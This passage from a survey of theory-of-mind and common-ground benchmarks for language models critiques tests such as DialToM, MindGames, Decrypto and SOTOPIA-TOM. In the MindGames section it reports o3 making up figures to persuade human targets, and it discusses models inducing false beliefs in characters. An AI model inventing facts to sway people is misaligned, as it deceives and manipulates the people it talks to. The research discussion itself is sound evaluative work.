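| A speaker's mistaken assumption about the other | 44.7% |
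| Belief before the change | 27.7% |

Nguyen and colleagues conclude that models have trouble retrieving a belief once a newer one has replaced it. The smaller Llama 3.1 8B answered only 12.1% of the questions about earlier beliefs correctly, well below chance, so it must have favored particular wrong answers. If it tended to pick the newest belief regardless of the question, it would do well on present beliefs and badly on earlier ones. A tester could ask it to list both beliefs in order, and success would show that it hadn't lost the earlier one. The study has no human baseline, so nobody knows how many of these questions people would get right.

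The high score for spotting changes is less impressive because the speakers signaled the changes with words such as "Actually" and "Wait". To stop a model from relying on these words, a tester can add them to turns where nothing changes and remove them from some of the turns where something does.

### Naming a state and forecasting what comes next

Yadav, Achananuparp and colleagues (2026) built a test called *DialToM* from transcripts of real people in counselling sessions, emotional support chats and attempts to persuade someone to give to charity. They cut the transcripts into 5,943 excerpts of about 200 words and made 35,658 questions about mental states and 5,943 about what happens next. GPT-4o supplied the mental states and the wrong options. Human verifiers checked only a sample, and the published scores come from the questions that passed, 999 about mental states and 523 about what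 happens next.

In the naming task, the model reads an excerpt and picks one person's belief, desire, intention, emotion, knowledge or trust from four options. In the forecasting task, it gets a short profile of that person's mental states, without the excerpt, and has to pick the real continuation from four options. GPT-5 scored 93% to 95% at naming but 15% to 17% at forecasting, below the 25% expected from guessing. Gemini 3 Pro scored at least 98% at naming and averaged about 83% at forecasting.

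Both tasks measure literal theory of mind. Yadav and colleagues call forecasting functional theory of mind, but in that task the model is still only predicting what someone else will say.

Random guessing should score about 25%, so most of the models must have preferred particular wrong options. The right option is what people really said, which can be hesitant and vague, whereas GPT-4o wrote the others. In one counselling example, the client finds drinking hard to avoid in social situations, according to the profile. In the real continuation, the client says only that alcohol is "just there", while in one invented option the client agrees that peer pressure makes it hard to say no, which arguably fits the profile better. When Yadav and colleagues replaced the invented options with excerpts from unrelated conversations, GPT-5's score on counselling rose from 15% to 95%.

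The missing conversation explains only part of the gap. On a sample of 100 questions, adding it raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's score from 28% to 65%, but GPT-5 still scored only 22.5%.

The verifiers had trouble with the forecasting questions too. Their agreement score was only 0.24 to 0.37 for the right option, compared with 0.57 to 0.92 for the wrong ones. But the answers are not arbitrary, because on a sample of 20 of the surviving counselling questions, a professional counsellor got all 20 right and a second expert got 16. Untrained participants did only the naming task and scored 24% to 32%, which is close to guessing. They also tended to pick the same wrong options, so their scores are a poor guide to how well people do.

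It isn't clear why Gemini 3 Pro did so much better at forecasting. In its written reasoning, it checked the options against the profile more thoroughly than GPT-5 did. Yadav and colleagues gave this reasoning to Mistral 24B, a weaker model, after masking references to the options. Mistral's score rose from 6% to 60% with Gemini's reasoning, but only to 7% with GPT-5's. They take this as evidence that Gemini had a method other models could follow. But the masked text could still give away the answer. In one case it repeats the client's words from the right option, so Mistral may simply have recognised them.

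Gemini may also have worked out how the test was made. In one passage, it reasoned that the profile in datasets like this usually interprets the correct excerpt. But it can't have relied only on spotting the real transcript, because it chose "none of the above" 80% to 95% of the time when Yadav and colleagues changed the profile so that no option fitted. That result is weak evidence that Gemini understood the profile, since Mistral 24B chose the same answer at least 97% of the time despite being one of the worst forecasters. Google withdrew Gemini 3 Pro in March 2026, so nobody can repeat the experiment with the same model.

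Several strong models scored lower on trust than on any other state. GPT-4.1 scored 78% on trust and at least 96% on each of the other states, while GPT-5 scored 84% on trust and at least 95% on the others. Gemini 3 Pro and DeepSeek V3 made few mistakes on trust. Trust may be harder to identify because people rarely say in 200 words of conversation how much they trust someone. The answers also had no fixed scale. Some described the other person as trustworthy and others as "moderately trustworthy", so two options might differ only in degree, with little in the text to decide between them. It would be clearer to ask whether the client is willing to act on the counsellor's advice.

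### Conversations and answer keys written by models

A conversation written by a model may contain that model's habits. Chen and colleagues found that the model writing their stories sometimes gave away too much of the answer, and they had to correct this by hand. A model may also do better on conversations written by a related model. In DToM-Track, Llama 3.3 70B scored highest on conversations written by an earlier Llama, though it may simply have been the best of the six models. Testers can check by having models from several families write conversations from the same belief tables and seeing whether the ranking changes. When a test puts real and invented text side by side, as DialToM does, one writer should rewrite all the options in the same style.

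The answer key can be wrong even when the conversation is good. Suppose a question asks which platform Ben thinks Ana believes it is after turn 4. The answer is still platform 5 if he noticed that his message didn't arrive, but probably platform 8 if he didn't. The tester has to add the missing fact to the conversation or drop the question. At least two people should answer every question without seeing the key, so that the tester can find the disputed ones and rewrite or remove them. Kim and colleagues removed about 8.6% of their question sets as erroneous. However, removing disputed questions can make a test less representative, because they may also be the most realistic.

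A tester can also have the model fill in the belief table itself, because a model can answer a question correctly and still get one of the beliefs wrong. In an example from *OmniToM* (Bawatneh, Sapkota and colleagues, 2026), Alice moves a ball after Bob has left. A model correctly says where Bob will look but is wrong about what Bob thinks Alice believes. The researchers had models list the beliefs in 895 stories and compared the lists with a key of 22,343 beliefs. The best model scored 61.6 out of 100 on a measure that penalises both missing and extra beliefs. When models were given the beliefs and only had to label them, for instance as true or false, the best got about 86% of the labels right.

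Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote the answer key, after Bawatneh and colleagues had compared its work with human answers for 21 other stories. A low score could mean a model misunderstood a story, or that it listed reasonable beliefs Claude had left out. Having people judge a sample of the extra beliefs would show how often each happens.

### What an observer never has to do

A model could answer every question about Ana and Ben correctly and still fail to warn Ana that she was heading for the wrong platform, because in a real conversation no question would prompt it to think about her beliefs. An observer test also can't show whether a model would ask Ana what she believed when it was unsure, or notice if she misunderstood something it said.

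*Understanding Mental States to Guide Social Influence in Multi-Person Group Dialogue* (Liang and Nakamura, 2026) presents SocialMindChange, a set of 96,000 questions about 1,200 groups of four characters. In some questions, the model picks what one character should say to encourage or calm another. People averaged 76.6% and GPT-4o scored 48.9%. But the model chooses from a list, and the other characters never react to its choice.

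## Testing whether a model acts on what its partner thinks

To test whether a model would warn Ana, a tester has to put the model in a situation where the warning matters and nobody asks about her beliefs. The model should succeed only if it finds out what its partner knows or wants and acts on it. The partners therefore have to differ, so that no single move works on all of them, and they have to ignore moves that have nothing to do with their mental states. Otherwise, a model could succeed by being charming or by saying everything it knows.

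### A game that punishes saying too much

*Do Large Language Models Have a Planning Theory of Mind?* (Moore, Cooper and colleagues, 2025) introduced MindGames, a persuasion game that comes close to meeting these conditions. A persuader and a target exchange messages about three proposals, each of which raises, lowers or has no effect on each of three things the target may care about. The target knows only five of the resulting nine facts. The persuader knows all nine and wants the target to choose a particular proposal.

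One of the game's topics is a school's lunch menu. In the made-up example below, the persuader wants proposal A. The target likes a healthy school budget, student choice and animal welfare, and gives a proposal 1 point for each of these it improves and −1 for each it makes worse. Brackets mark the four facts the target doesn't know.

| Proposal | School budget | Student choice | Animal welfare | Score if told nothing | Score if told the right two facts | Score if told everything |
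|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | +1 | −1 | (+1) | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| B | 0 | (+1) | (+1) | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| C | +1 | 0 | (−1) | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The target chooses C if the persuader says nothing and B if it reveals everything. To win, the persuader must reveal both that A is good for animals and that C is bad for them, while withholding B's advantages. Revealing only one of those two facts ties A with C, and in a tie the target stays with the proposal it preferred first.

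Which facts to reveal depends on what the target values. After hearing the same two facts, a target who disliked animal welfare would score A at −1 and C at 2, and be more set on C than before.

Luck rarely helps. A persuader who reveals *n* facts at random, sometimes repeating one, wins with probability

(7/9)ⁿ × [1 − 2(6/7)ⁿ + (5/7)ⁿ].

The first part is the chance of never mentioning either of the two facts that should stay secret. The part in brackets is the chance that *n* draws from the remaining seven facts include both useful ones. The result peaks at 7.5%, when *n* is six.

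In this example, though, the persuader can win without any idea of what the target values. It could ask which proposal the target prefers, then reveal everything about that proposal and A, and nothing about the third. A tester can prevent this by including a drawback of A among the facts the persuader needs to withhold. Moore, Cooper and colleagues (2026) acknowledge in *Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind* that beating the random persuader does not rule out simple strategies.

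### Hiding the target's mind

In the first experiment, the target was a "rational bot", a program that adds up the scores and picks the highest total. GPT-4o sorted each of the persuader's messages by whether it revealed a fact or asked what the target knew or valued, and the bot sent back a scripted reply. The bot answered questions truthfully but gave no information unless asked. It accepted every fact it was given, and other kinds of argument had no effect on it.

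Each persuader played one of two versions. In the revealed version, the persuader could see what the target knew and valued, and could win with a single message. In the hidden version, the persuader had to ask for this information. The revealed version is a control that tests whether a model can work out which facts to use when it already knows what the target thinks. A model that passes this control but fails the hidden version has trouble finding out what the target thinks or using what it learns.

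The second and third experiments replaced the bot with people. In the second, human targets received the same kind of assigned values and partial information as the bot, and earned $1 whenever they chose the best proposal for those values. In the third, they acted on their own values, which the researchers estimated from a survey. The table shows how often people and o3, a reasoning model that OpenAI released in April 2025, won each version.

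| Target | Persuader | Hidden | Revealed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rational bot | People | 29% of 202 games | 22% of 199 |
| Rational bot | o3 | 6% of about 200 | 65% of about 200 |
| Person with assigned values | People | 34% of 44 | 35% of 62 |
| Person with assigned values | o3 | 51% of 43 | 66% of 35 |
| Person with own values | People | 37% of 57 | 54% of 48 |
| Person with own values | o3 | 43% of 23 | 94% of 18 |

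Against the bot, o3 did much better than the 124 human persuaders when it was shown the target's mental state, and no better than chance when it wasn't. Some of the human persuaders won every game they played, and others won none.

In the hidden version, people asked an average of 6.1 questions and revealed 2.5 facts, while o3 asked 4.7 and revealed 5.3. o3 also tended to argue before asking questions. In one published game, it spent three messages praising proposal A for speeding up AI development and building public trust. In its fourth message, it asked whether the bot wanted those things and learned that the bot disliked both.

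In a check of 74 messages, GPT-4o missed 8 of the 34 that revealed a fact, so the bot would have ignored some of what persuaders told it. That may have lowered everyone's scores, but it can't easily explain why o3 won 65% of games in one version and 6% in the other, because the same bot read o3's messages in both.

### Persuading people without finding out what they think

With human targets, o3 did at least as well as human persuaders in both versions, though its lead was statistically significant only in the revealed one. The samples were small, with 152 participants in the second experiment and 79 in the third. The researchers also dropped every game in which the target's first choice didn't fit the target's own values, which removed 182 games from the second experiment and 224 from the third. The 94% in the table is 17 wins in the 18 games left from 83 completed ones. When the dropped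 games were included, o3's lead in the third experiment was significant in the hidden version too.

In the hidden version of the second experiment, o3 asked only 0.4 questions per game and still won half its games. Moore and colleagues worked out that the rational bot, given the same facts, would have chosen the persuader's proposal in 2% of those games. Most of o3's success with people therefore came from something the bot doesn't respond to.

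Some of this was harmless. In the second experiment, people made the same choice as the bot would have in 61% of games and an equally good one in another 20%. In the remaining 19% they did better than the bot, partly because they didn't insist on their first preference when two proposals were tied. They also told persuaders what they wanted without being asked.

But o3 also made things up. The game specifies only whether a proposal raises, lowers or doesn't affect something. In a published conversation about ocean energy, o3 told a target that the turbines in its preferred proposal would raise local biodiversity by more than 20% and that 2% of power sales would go to the local town. Figures like these could persuade someone regardless of what they value, and a target who accepts them is trusting the persuader, which needs to be measured separately.

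A high rate of persuasion is therefore poor evidence of theory of mind. o3 won 6% of its hidden games against a bot that responded only to the right facts and 51% against people. This shows that o3 could win without finding out what its human targets thought, not that it ignored what they thought. The same is true of human persuaders. They won 29% of their hidden games against the bot, but what they told human targets would have persuaded the bot only 2% of the time. People who can work out what a partner thinks may not do so when an easier approach works.

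A tester would therefore use the bot to measure the ability, and people to see whether the ability makes any difference. Because o3 is now more than a year and a half old, its scores matter less than the gap between them.

### Coordinating with someone who knows something different

In MindGames, the persuader tries to change what the target thinks. In other games, a model must choose its words to suit what different players already know.

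*The Decrypto Benchmark for Multi-Agent Reasoning and Theory of Mind* (Lupu, Willi and Foerster, 2025) turns the board game Decrypto into a test. Two teammates, Alice and Bob, share four secret keywords, such as *star*, *jazz*, *thunder* and *plane*. In each round, Alice draws a code of three different digits and gives a public hint for each. For the code 2-3-4, she might say "bass", "Zeus" and "takeoff". Bob and an eavesdropper, Eve, both try to guess the code. Eve doesn't know the keywords but has seen all the earlier hints and codes. Alice and Bob lose if Bob guesses wrong twice or Eve guesses right twice, and win if they last eight rounds.

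Alice has to consider both Eve, who will crack hints that are too obvious, and Bob, who won't understand hints that are too obscure. But a team can also do well because its members think alike. Lupu and colleagues wrote a simple program that picks hints using statistics on which words appear together. When it could choose from a wide range of hints, it did very well with a copy of itself, but most games with a partner that used different statistics ended in miscommunication. Testers should therefore pair a model with unfamiliar partners, including people.

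To compare models with people, the researchers recorded ten games in which pairs of humans played against Llama 3.1 70B as Eve. The humans won four. The researchers then replayed the games with a model in Bob's place. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a reasoning model from February 2025, won 17% on average, and no other model won more than 7%. Claude guessed wrong only slightly more often than the human Bobs, about 13 times compared with 11, but two mistakes are enough to lose a game.

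In these replays, Alice had written her hints for a human Bob and couldn't adjust them when the model misunderstood. The replays are a fair test of whether a model understands hints meant for someone else, but they provide little evidence of how well a person and a model would do if they could learn from each other's mistakes.

Lupu and colleagues also built versions of two classic experiments into the game. In the first, psychologists show a child a Smarties box that turns out to contain pencils, then ask what the child thought was inside before opening it. In the Decrypto version, Eve guesses the keywords. In a separate prompt, she learns the real ones and has to say what she would have guessed before. To pass the easier version, her answer only has to differ from the real keywords, and most models managed this. In the harder version, it has to match her actual guess, and no model managed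 this more than 10% of the time. But the second prompt didn't include her first guess, so a failure may only mean that the model's guesses vary.

The other experiment adapts Jean Piaget's Three Mountain Problem, which tests whether children can describe a scene from someone else's viewpoint. Alice gives hints and then has to predict Eve's guess. Every model except Llama 3.1 70B predicted that Eve would guess the right code in nearly every round, but Eve did so only about 52% of the time. Lupu and colleagues conclude that the models were using their own knowledge of the keywords instead of reasoning from Eve's position.

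The numbers alone don't support that conclusion. If Eve finds the right code about half the time, it is probably her most likely guess in most rounds, so Alice should usually predict it if she wants to be right as often as possible. The models' written reasoning is better evidence. Some models expected Eve to succeed even in the first round, when she has no information about the code and a 1 in 24 chance of guessing it. A tester could avoid the problem by asking Alice how likely Eve is to find the code. A good answer would start at about 4% and rise as Eve sees more hints.

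Rocca, Boukortt and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Sally-Anne*, tested something similar without any conversation. Two copies of a model each receive a profession and the same four words, and they win by choosing the same word without communicating. An option that people settle on this way because it stands out is called a Schelling point. In one game, a tailor and a surgeon choose from *bicycle*, *scalpel*, *fabric* and *stitches*.

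| Who knows the other's job | Expected word | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Both players | *stitches* | It fits both jobs |
| Only the tailor | *scalpel* | The surgeon can only go by her own job, and the tailor knows this |
| Neither player | *bicycle* | It has nothing to do with either job |

The words stay the same, and the expected answer changes only with who knows what. A model that always picks the word it associates most strongly with its own job can't do well in all three conditions.

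Of the 14 models, only Gemini 3.1 Pro came close to doing so. It chose the expected word nearly every time in the first two conditions, but did poorly in the third unless prompted to consider what the other player knew. Most of the others succeeded in about 20% to 30% of games when one player knew more than the other. Two players choosing at random would both pick the expected word about 6% of the time (1/4 × 1/4).

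Gemini 3.1 Pro was the only large frontier model in the test, and it also wrote the scenarios, so its own word associations may have helped it. The expected answer in the third condition is also debatable. The tailor can see *scalpel* and *stitches* on the list, might guess the other player is a surgeon, and could sensibly choose *stitches*. If both copies reasoned this way, they would win the game, but Rocca and colleagues would count the match as accidental. No people played, so we don't know whether *bicycle* would stand out to them.

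### Changing beliefs without talking

A tester can also remove persuasion from the task. In *Theory of Mind and Persuasion Beyond Conversation*, Slater, Mecattaf and colleagues (2026) told models what certain characters should end up believing, and the models could move people and objects between rooms to produce those beliefs. In the Sally story, this would mean making Sally believe the marble is in the basket when it is in the box. The model could let her see the marble in the basket, send her out and then move it to the box. Some goals involve beliefs about beliefs, and the hardest tasks combine three goals that must all be met at the end.

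The characters always go where the model sends them and believe what they see, so persuasive language doesn't help. The model doesn't need to ask them anything either, because it can work out their beliefs from what they have seen. In this respect, the task resembles the revealed version of MindGames.

GPT-5, released in August 2025, completed about 80% of the 600 tasks and was the only one of six models to beat the human group. The comparison with people is rough because the 40 participants had already passed two simple tasks of the same kind, and they dragged objects around a screen while the models used text commands. People's scores varied less than the models' between settings such as a hospital and a wedding.

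For each task, the researchers also wrote a story in which the goal was met and asked the models what the characters believed. The table shows the 440 tasks that involve a false belief, with percentages calculated from the published counts.

| Model | Answered every question correctly | Produced the beliefs |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 77% | 80% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 81% | 48% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 81% | 36% |
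| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 84% | 34% |

Of these four models, GPT-5 ranked last and Gemini 2.5 Pro first at answering questions about beliefs. The order reversed when the models had to act on those beliefs, much as it did in the rock-paper-scissors experiments. GPT-5 also completed 74 tasks for which it had answered at least one question wrongly, so a model that answers wrongly may still be able to handle the same beliefs when it acts.

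All the models and the human participants produced true beliefs in others more easily than false ones. Slater and colleagues see this as good news for safety, because deceiving people requires giving them false beliefs. But producing false beliefs may also be a harder task, since it usually requires keeping someone from seeing something, and the gap was much smaller for GPT-5.

### Sharing, withholding and asking

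At work, people often have to pass information to one colleague and keep it from another. *SOTOPIA-TOM* (YS, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents 160 scenarios built around this problem. Three to five copies of a model play colleagues who can send public or private messages. In one scenario, a manager, a finance officer and a human resources officer plan layoffs. The human resources officer knows that a particular employee is on protected leave and must not reveal this.

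Each model receives scores for sharing the right facts with the right people, asking the right colleague for what it needs, getting that information quickly and keeping secrets. These are combined into an overall score from 0 to 1, which one weak score can drag down even when the others are high. GPT-5 achieved the best overall score, 0.62, when given extra prompts to analyse what its colleagues wanted and believed.

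Asking was the weakest skill by far. With those prompts, GPT-5 scored 0.78 for sharing and 0.29 for asking, and no model in the main comparison scored above 0.32 for asking. In about 80% of the asking failures across the models, the model never asked anyone, rather than asking the wrong person or using the wrong channel.

However, the asking score doesn't count information that a model receives without asking. GPT-5 scored 0.99 for speed, so its colleagues were probably telling it much of what it needed before it had a chance to ask, leaving it less to ask about. To measure asking fairly, a tester would have to give some colleagues information that they share only on request, as the rational bot does.

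The secrets are also a limited test of theory of mind. The instructions list what each colleague may and may not share, so a model can keep a secret by following its list, without considering what anyone else knows.

### Poor planning or poor theory of mind

These tests differ in which shortcuts they block and in what else could make a model fail.

| Test | What it prevents a model from relying on | Another reason a model might fail |
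|---|---|---|
| MindGames with the bot | Rhetoric, or revealing everything | It doesn't think to ask |
| Decrypto | Hints that are clear to everyone | It associates words differently from its partner |
| Schelling-point game | One favourite word | It sees a different word as the obvious choice |
| Belief-inducing task | Talking | It loses track of a long plan |
| SOTOPIA-TOM | Sharing everything or nothing | Its colleagues told it before it asked |

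To win the hidden version of MindGames, the persuader has to ask about the target's values and knowledge, remember the answers, work out which facts to reveal, and reveal only those. A model that plans badly could fail even if it understood that people have different beliefs and wishes. Moore and colleagues accept that poor planning or memory could explain part of o3's result.

The revealed version partly answers this objection, because o3 won 65% of those games and so could usually work out which facts to reveal and withhold. The objection still applies to asking questions, which the earlier study tested directly with o1-preview, a 2024 predecessor of o3. In the ordinary hidden version, o1-preview won between 10% and 20% of games, depending on which of the paper's figures is used. It won 60% after seeing an example of a successful game and 80% when it had to choose in every turn between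 asking a question and revealing a fact. These percentages are rough because each variant had only 20 games, but the improvement is large.

So o1-preview could ask useful questions and act on the answers, but seldom did so unprompted. Moore and colleagues argue that knowing to ask is itself part of theory of mind, because someone who understands other people well would realise that their preferences may differ. That seems fair as a description of people, but a model that improves this much when the format reminds it to ask probably has a habit of not asking, rather than no grasp of what other people might want. The same reminders didn't help weaker models such as GPT-4o, which asked more questions and still lost.

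An experiment in SOTOPIA-TOM also points towards planning. GPT-4o kept running notes either on what its colleagues knew and wanted or only on its own goals and progress. The notes about colleagues led to better sharing (0.54 compared with 0.47) and fewer serious leaks (2.7% compared with 7.1%), while asking was better with the notes about itself (0.33 compared with 0.27). For this model at least, asking seems to depend more on noticing what information it lacks than on thinking about other people.

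In the belief-inducing task, Gemini 2.5 Pro correctly answered every question about the characters' beliefs but failed to produce those beliefs in 238 of the 440 false-belief tasks. In these cases, it could follow the beliefs in a finished story, so the problem is more likely to be planning.

The best way to separate the two explanations is to keep the plan the same but remove the need to reason about a mind, as Zaitchik did when she replaced Sally's outdated belief with an outdated photograph. In MindGames, the target could become a machine with unknown settings and missing data, which the model has to query before it changes anything. Moore and colleagues did something close to this when they told models they were dealing with an automated system and left out words such as "think" and "believe". With that wording, o1-preview asked for all the information it needed more often than in the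 ordinary version. A full test would use the same payoff tables in both versions and have people play both too. If a model queries the machine properly but doesn't question the person, poor planning can't be the whole explanation.

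## Measuring mutual understanding in games with a checkable answer

In an open conversation, it is hard to tell whether two partners mean the same thing by their words. In the picture-matching task, every description has a right answer, so a tester can measure understanding without asking anyone how well the conversation went.

### What should change from round to round

A good score in one round is weak evidence of common ground, because a director can get one by describing every picture at length. The tester therefore looks at how the same partners change over repeated rounds. As they build common ground, they should make fewer mistakes, need fewer words and turns, and keep using the names they have settled on.

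Each of these changes can happen without common ground. Accuracy can rise because the matcher gets used to the pictures, messages can shrink because the director gets bored, and words can recur because the director copies an old message. Common ground is a better explanation when accuracy rises or stays high while messages shrink to names used earlier in the exchange.

*LLMs and people both learn to form conventions* (Jones, Lombardi and colleagues, 2026) found this pattern in pairs of students who described ten tangrams to each other five times. Accuracy rose from 81% to 93%, while the average description shrank from 20 words to 6. To rule out general practice as the cause, a tester can mix in figures that appear only once. If partners are agreeing on names, they should improve more on the figures that recur (*Ad hoc conceptual pacts generalize to undiscussed objects*, 2025).

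### Counting shared words

Zeng and colleagues measured how far partners keep their names by comparing each description of a basket with the previous round's description of the same basket:

overlap in round *i* = (content words shared by the descriptions in rounds *i* − 1 and *i*) ÷ (content words in the round *i* description)

Content words are words that carry meaning, unlike "the" and "with". Suppose a director says "the squat basket with a grinning rabbit face" in round 1 and "the grinning rabbit" in round 2. Both content words in the round 2 description appeared in round 1, so the overlap is 2 ÷ 2 = 1. If the director had used the two descriptions in the reverse order, the overlap would be 2 ÷ 5 = 0.4, because adding new words lowers the score while dropping words doesn't.

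A director who repeats the long description word for word also gets an overlap score of 1. Zeng and colleagues therefore count overlap as a sign of a conceptual pact only if the descriptions also get shorter.

Overlap scores from different studies may not be comparable. Jones and colleagues used the Jaccard index, which divides the number of shared words by the number of distinct words across both descriptions. Shortening the rabbit description gives a score of only 0.4, while repeating it in full gives 1. By the last block of their game, human pairs scored 0.43 and pairs of GPT-5 models scored about twice that. Part of this gap arises because GPT-5 hardly shortened its descriptions.

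Counting words can also miss common ground altogether. One person in Zeng and colleagues' experiment called a basket "the one we worked hard on last time". It probably shares no content words with earlier descriptions of the basket, but only the partner who had been there could understand the phrase.

### People and GPT-5.2 sorting baskets

Each round of the basket experiment had 12 baskets to put in order, which the matcher saw mixed with several others. Partners kept their roles throughout. Zeng and colleagues turned off GPT-5.2's reasoning so that it would reply at roughly conversational speed. The table shows the average change per round, based on a straight line fitted to the results.

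| Director | Matcher | Pairs | Change in accuracy per round | Change in words per round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person | Person | 32 | +4.0 points | −75 |
| GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.2 | 18 | −5.3 points | +11 |
| GPT-5.2 | Person | 17 | −15.3 points | −25 |
| Person | GPT-5.2 | 22 | −1.1 points | −129 |

Accuracy changed statistically significantly in every group except the last, while the number of words changed significantly only for human pairs. Human pairs' accuracy rose from about 80% to above 90%. Pairs of GPT-5.2 models started higher, at 92%, but fell to 77%, and used about 1,400 words in every round. When GPT-5.2 directed a person, accuracy started at about 85%, and a loss of 15.3 points a round adds up to about 46 points by round 4.

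Overlap alone would have been misleading. It never fell below 60% for pairs of GPT-5.2 models, compared with just above 50% for human pairs, because GPT-5.2 kept giving much the same long descriptions.

The fall in accuracy is harder to interpret than the length of the messages, because it may partly reflect trouble keeping one's place in a grid of 12 pictures, which is a different skill from building common ground. Zeng and colleagues noticed that in later rounds, GPT-5.2 sometimes described the baskets in the wrong order or described the wrong basket. A tester can remove the need to keep track of the grid by showing the director one target at a time, as Jones and colleagues did. In their game, accuracy for pairs of GPT-5 models rose from 56% to 99%. However, their models also did some reasoning, and both partners learned the right answer after every description, so showing one target at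 a time may not be why accuracy rose.

Zeng and colleagues also tried other settings with pairs of models, but ran only one or two sessions of each, so one misplaced basket changes a result by 4 to 8 points. With a simpler prompt, GPT-5.2's accuracy again fell, from 100% to 75%. In the last round, its accuracy was 92% with low or medium reasoning and 100% with high reasoning. Pairs of different models did worse. GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro ended at 50% whichever model directed, while GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5 ended at 8% with one model directing and 63% with the other.

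Accuracy didn't rise steadily in the runs with reasoning turned on, so Zeng and colleagues see no evidence of common ground there either. But accuracy in those runs started above 90%, which left little room for it to rise. The large drop in the main experiment also didn't recur, so it may have come from turning reasoning off.

The messages stayed long, with between 1,134 and 1,809 words in the last round. In the high-reasoning run, the number of words describing baskets fell by about half, from 663 to 327, but the total fell only from 1,981 to 1,809. Much of the rest was probably confirmation. The instructions told GPT-5.2, as director, to encourage the matcher to confirm each basket before moving on, so the prompt may account for some of the extra words.

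### Partners who never met

High overlap in wording between two models may mean only that they describe things alike. Two copies of GPT-5 that have never exchanged a message might both call a figure a three-pronged crown. To measure this effect, Wang, Mishra and colleagues (2026), in *Aligned but Not Partner-Specific*, matched a round from one conversation with a round from another about the same figure and measured how much wording the two shared. They call a set of rounds matched this way a pseudo-dyad. Both partners in a pseudo-dyad have experience describing the figure, but not to each other.

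The human data came from 42 pairs who played a spoken tangram game. In each round, one player describes a single highlighted piece on a board of 20, and the other has to pick it out. They swap roles after each correct guess. Wang and colleagues had 45 pairs of GPT-5 models play a typed version.

GPT-5 identified the piece in 95% of rounds, and people did so in 99.8%. When a piece came up for the second time, people described it in 47% fewer words (15 instead of 29), but GPT-5 used only 4% fewer (69 instead of 72).

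Wang and colleagues measured overlap by counting the turns that contained at least one expression both partners used, treating close variants such as "angular shape" and "angled form" as the same. About one in five human turns contained one, and the odds were nearly seven times as high for real partners as for pseudo-dyads, which pair speakers who never talked to each other. For GPT-5, 97.9% of turns contained one with real partners and 98.2% with pseudo-dyads. Because the pseudo-dyads overlapped just as much, GPT-5's high overlap in real conversations doesn't show mutual understanding.

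The value of this control depends on how well the rounds match. Two matched rounds always had to be about the same figure, and their positions in their conversations could differ by at most two rounds. The matching program also looked for a similar number of turns and the same outcome, but dropped these requirements when it found no match. It started with the longest conversations and used each one only once. This produced 20 pseudo-dyads with 238 rounds for GPT-5, and 21 with 204 rounds for people.

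GPT-5's two rounds had to be about exactly the same piece, while the human rounds only had to be about pieces with the same outline, which could differ in colour or size. All the GPT-5 pairs also saw boards from one human session, while the human data came from 42 sessions. Both differences probably raise the overlap in GPT-5's pseudo-dyads relative to the human ones.

The program also had to leave out 31% of the human rounds because the guesser picked a piece without speaking. Some of these may be the rounds in which a short name worked best. The program combined the two conversations with the highest total score, but larger differences between rounds also raise that score. The limit of two rounds kept this effect small, and 82% of GPT-5's matched rounds and 42% of the human ones came at exactly the same point.

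A bigger problem is that the measure could hardly have shown a difference for GPT-5. Its turns averaged 59 tokens (words or pieces of words), compared with 7 for people, and almost any two messages as long as GPT-5's about the same figure will share some expression.

Counting the expressions gives a slightly different result. Real GPT-5 partners shared an average of 68 expressions over 20 rounds (3.4 per round), and pseudo-dyads shared 26 over 12 rounds (2.2 per round). The comparison is rough, because a longer conversation offers more chances to repeat something said earlier, but it suggests that shared history may have had a small effect. Wang and colleagues also call the effect marginal rather than absent.

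A tester who can run new games can change the history directly. *Context informs pragmatic interpretation in vision-language models* (2025) has matchers read ten recorded tangram games in the original order, shuffled or backwards. If a matcher understands "the ice skater" just as well before reading the longer descriptions that led to it, its understanding of the name doesn't depend on the earlier exchange.

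The tester can also give the director a new partner halfway through. Bingham (2026) notes in *A Dynamic-Semantics Framework for Grounding Human Referring Expressions in Visual Perceptual Data* that people who have settled on a name with one partner may need to negotiate another with the next. A director that keeps track of common ground should therefore return to a fuller description for the new partner, while one that is only repeating itself will keep using the old name.

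### Splitting a fixed budget over more turns

Partners can also use conversation to solve a problem that neither could solve alone. *MT-PINGEVAL* (Eisenstein, Huot and colleagues, 2026) measures how much conversation helps in games where each player has private information, such as a picture, that would take too many words to pass on in full.

They classify games by level of interactivity, the number of limited-length messages a capable pair needs to reach a given score. For example, suppose Ana has to name the platform for her train, and only Ben has the timetable.

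| Level | Example |
|---|---|
| 0 | Ana already knows the platform |
| 1 | The timetable lists three trains, so Ben can send all of it in one message |
| 2 | The timetable lists 300 trains, so Ana has to say which one she wants before Ben can answer |

If Ben could send a message of any length, he could copy out all 300 trains, and the level 2 game would become level 1. The games therefore need a word limit to make conversation necessary. A game's level also depends on the players, because a skilled pair may find a way to say more in fewer messages.

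Eisenstein and colleagues gave each player 128 tokens, or roughly 100 words, and split them over 2, 4, 8 or 16 turns. Each player had one message of up to 128 tokens in the two-turn version and eight messages of up to 16 tokens in the 16-turn version.

An ideal pair should never do worse with 16 turns than with two. In the two-turn version, one player sends a long message and the other answers. With 16 turns, the first player could send the same message in eight pieces, and the second could wait for the last piece and give the same answer. If the second player can say something useful between pieces, the pair should do better.

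Eisenstein and colleagues extend this argument to any increase in the number of turns, but it holds strictly only for a comparison with two turns, because players lose the tokens from any turn they spend waiting. With four turns, Ana can send 64 tokens, read a 64-token reply and then send another 64. With 16 turns of 16 tokens each, she would need four of her turns to send the same first message and Ben would need four of his to reply, which would leave her only one turn of 16 tokens for her second message.

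Extra turns seldom helped. The test used 1,000 examples of each game and five models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4o. In one game, each player sees one of two pictures, and they have to answer a question about both. Gemini 2.5 Pro with reasoning answered 61.5% of the questions correctly with two turns and 58.8% with 16. A difference of 2.7 points could easily be due to chance in a sample of this size, so the result is better evidence that extra turns didn't help than that they hurt. Without reasoning, the model improved from 53.2% to 59.3%. Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that reasoning and conversation may sometimes help in similar ways.

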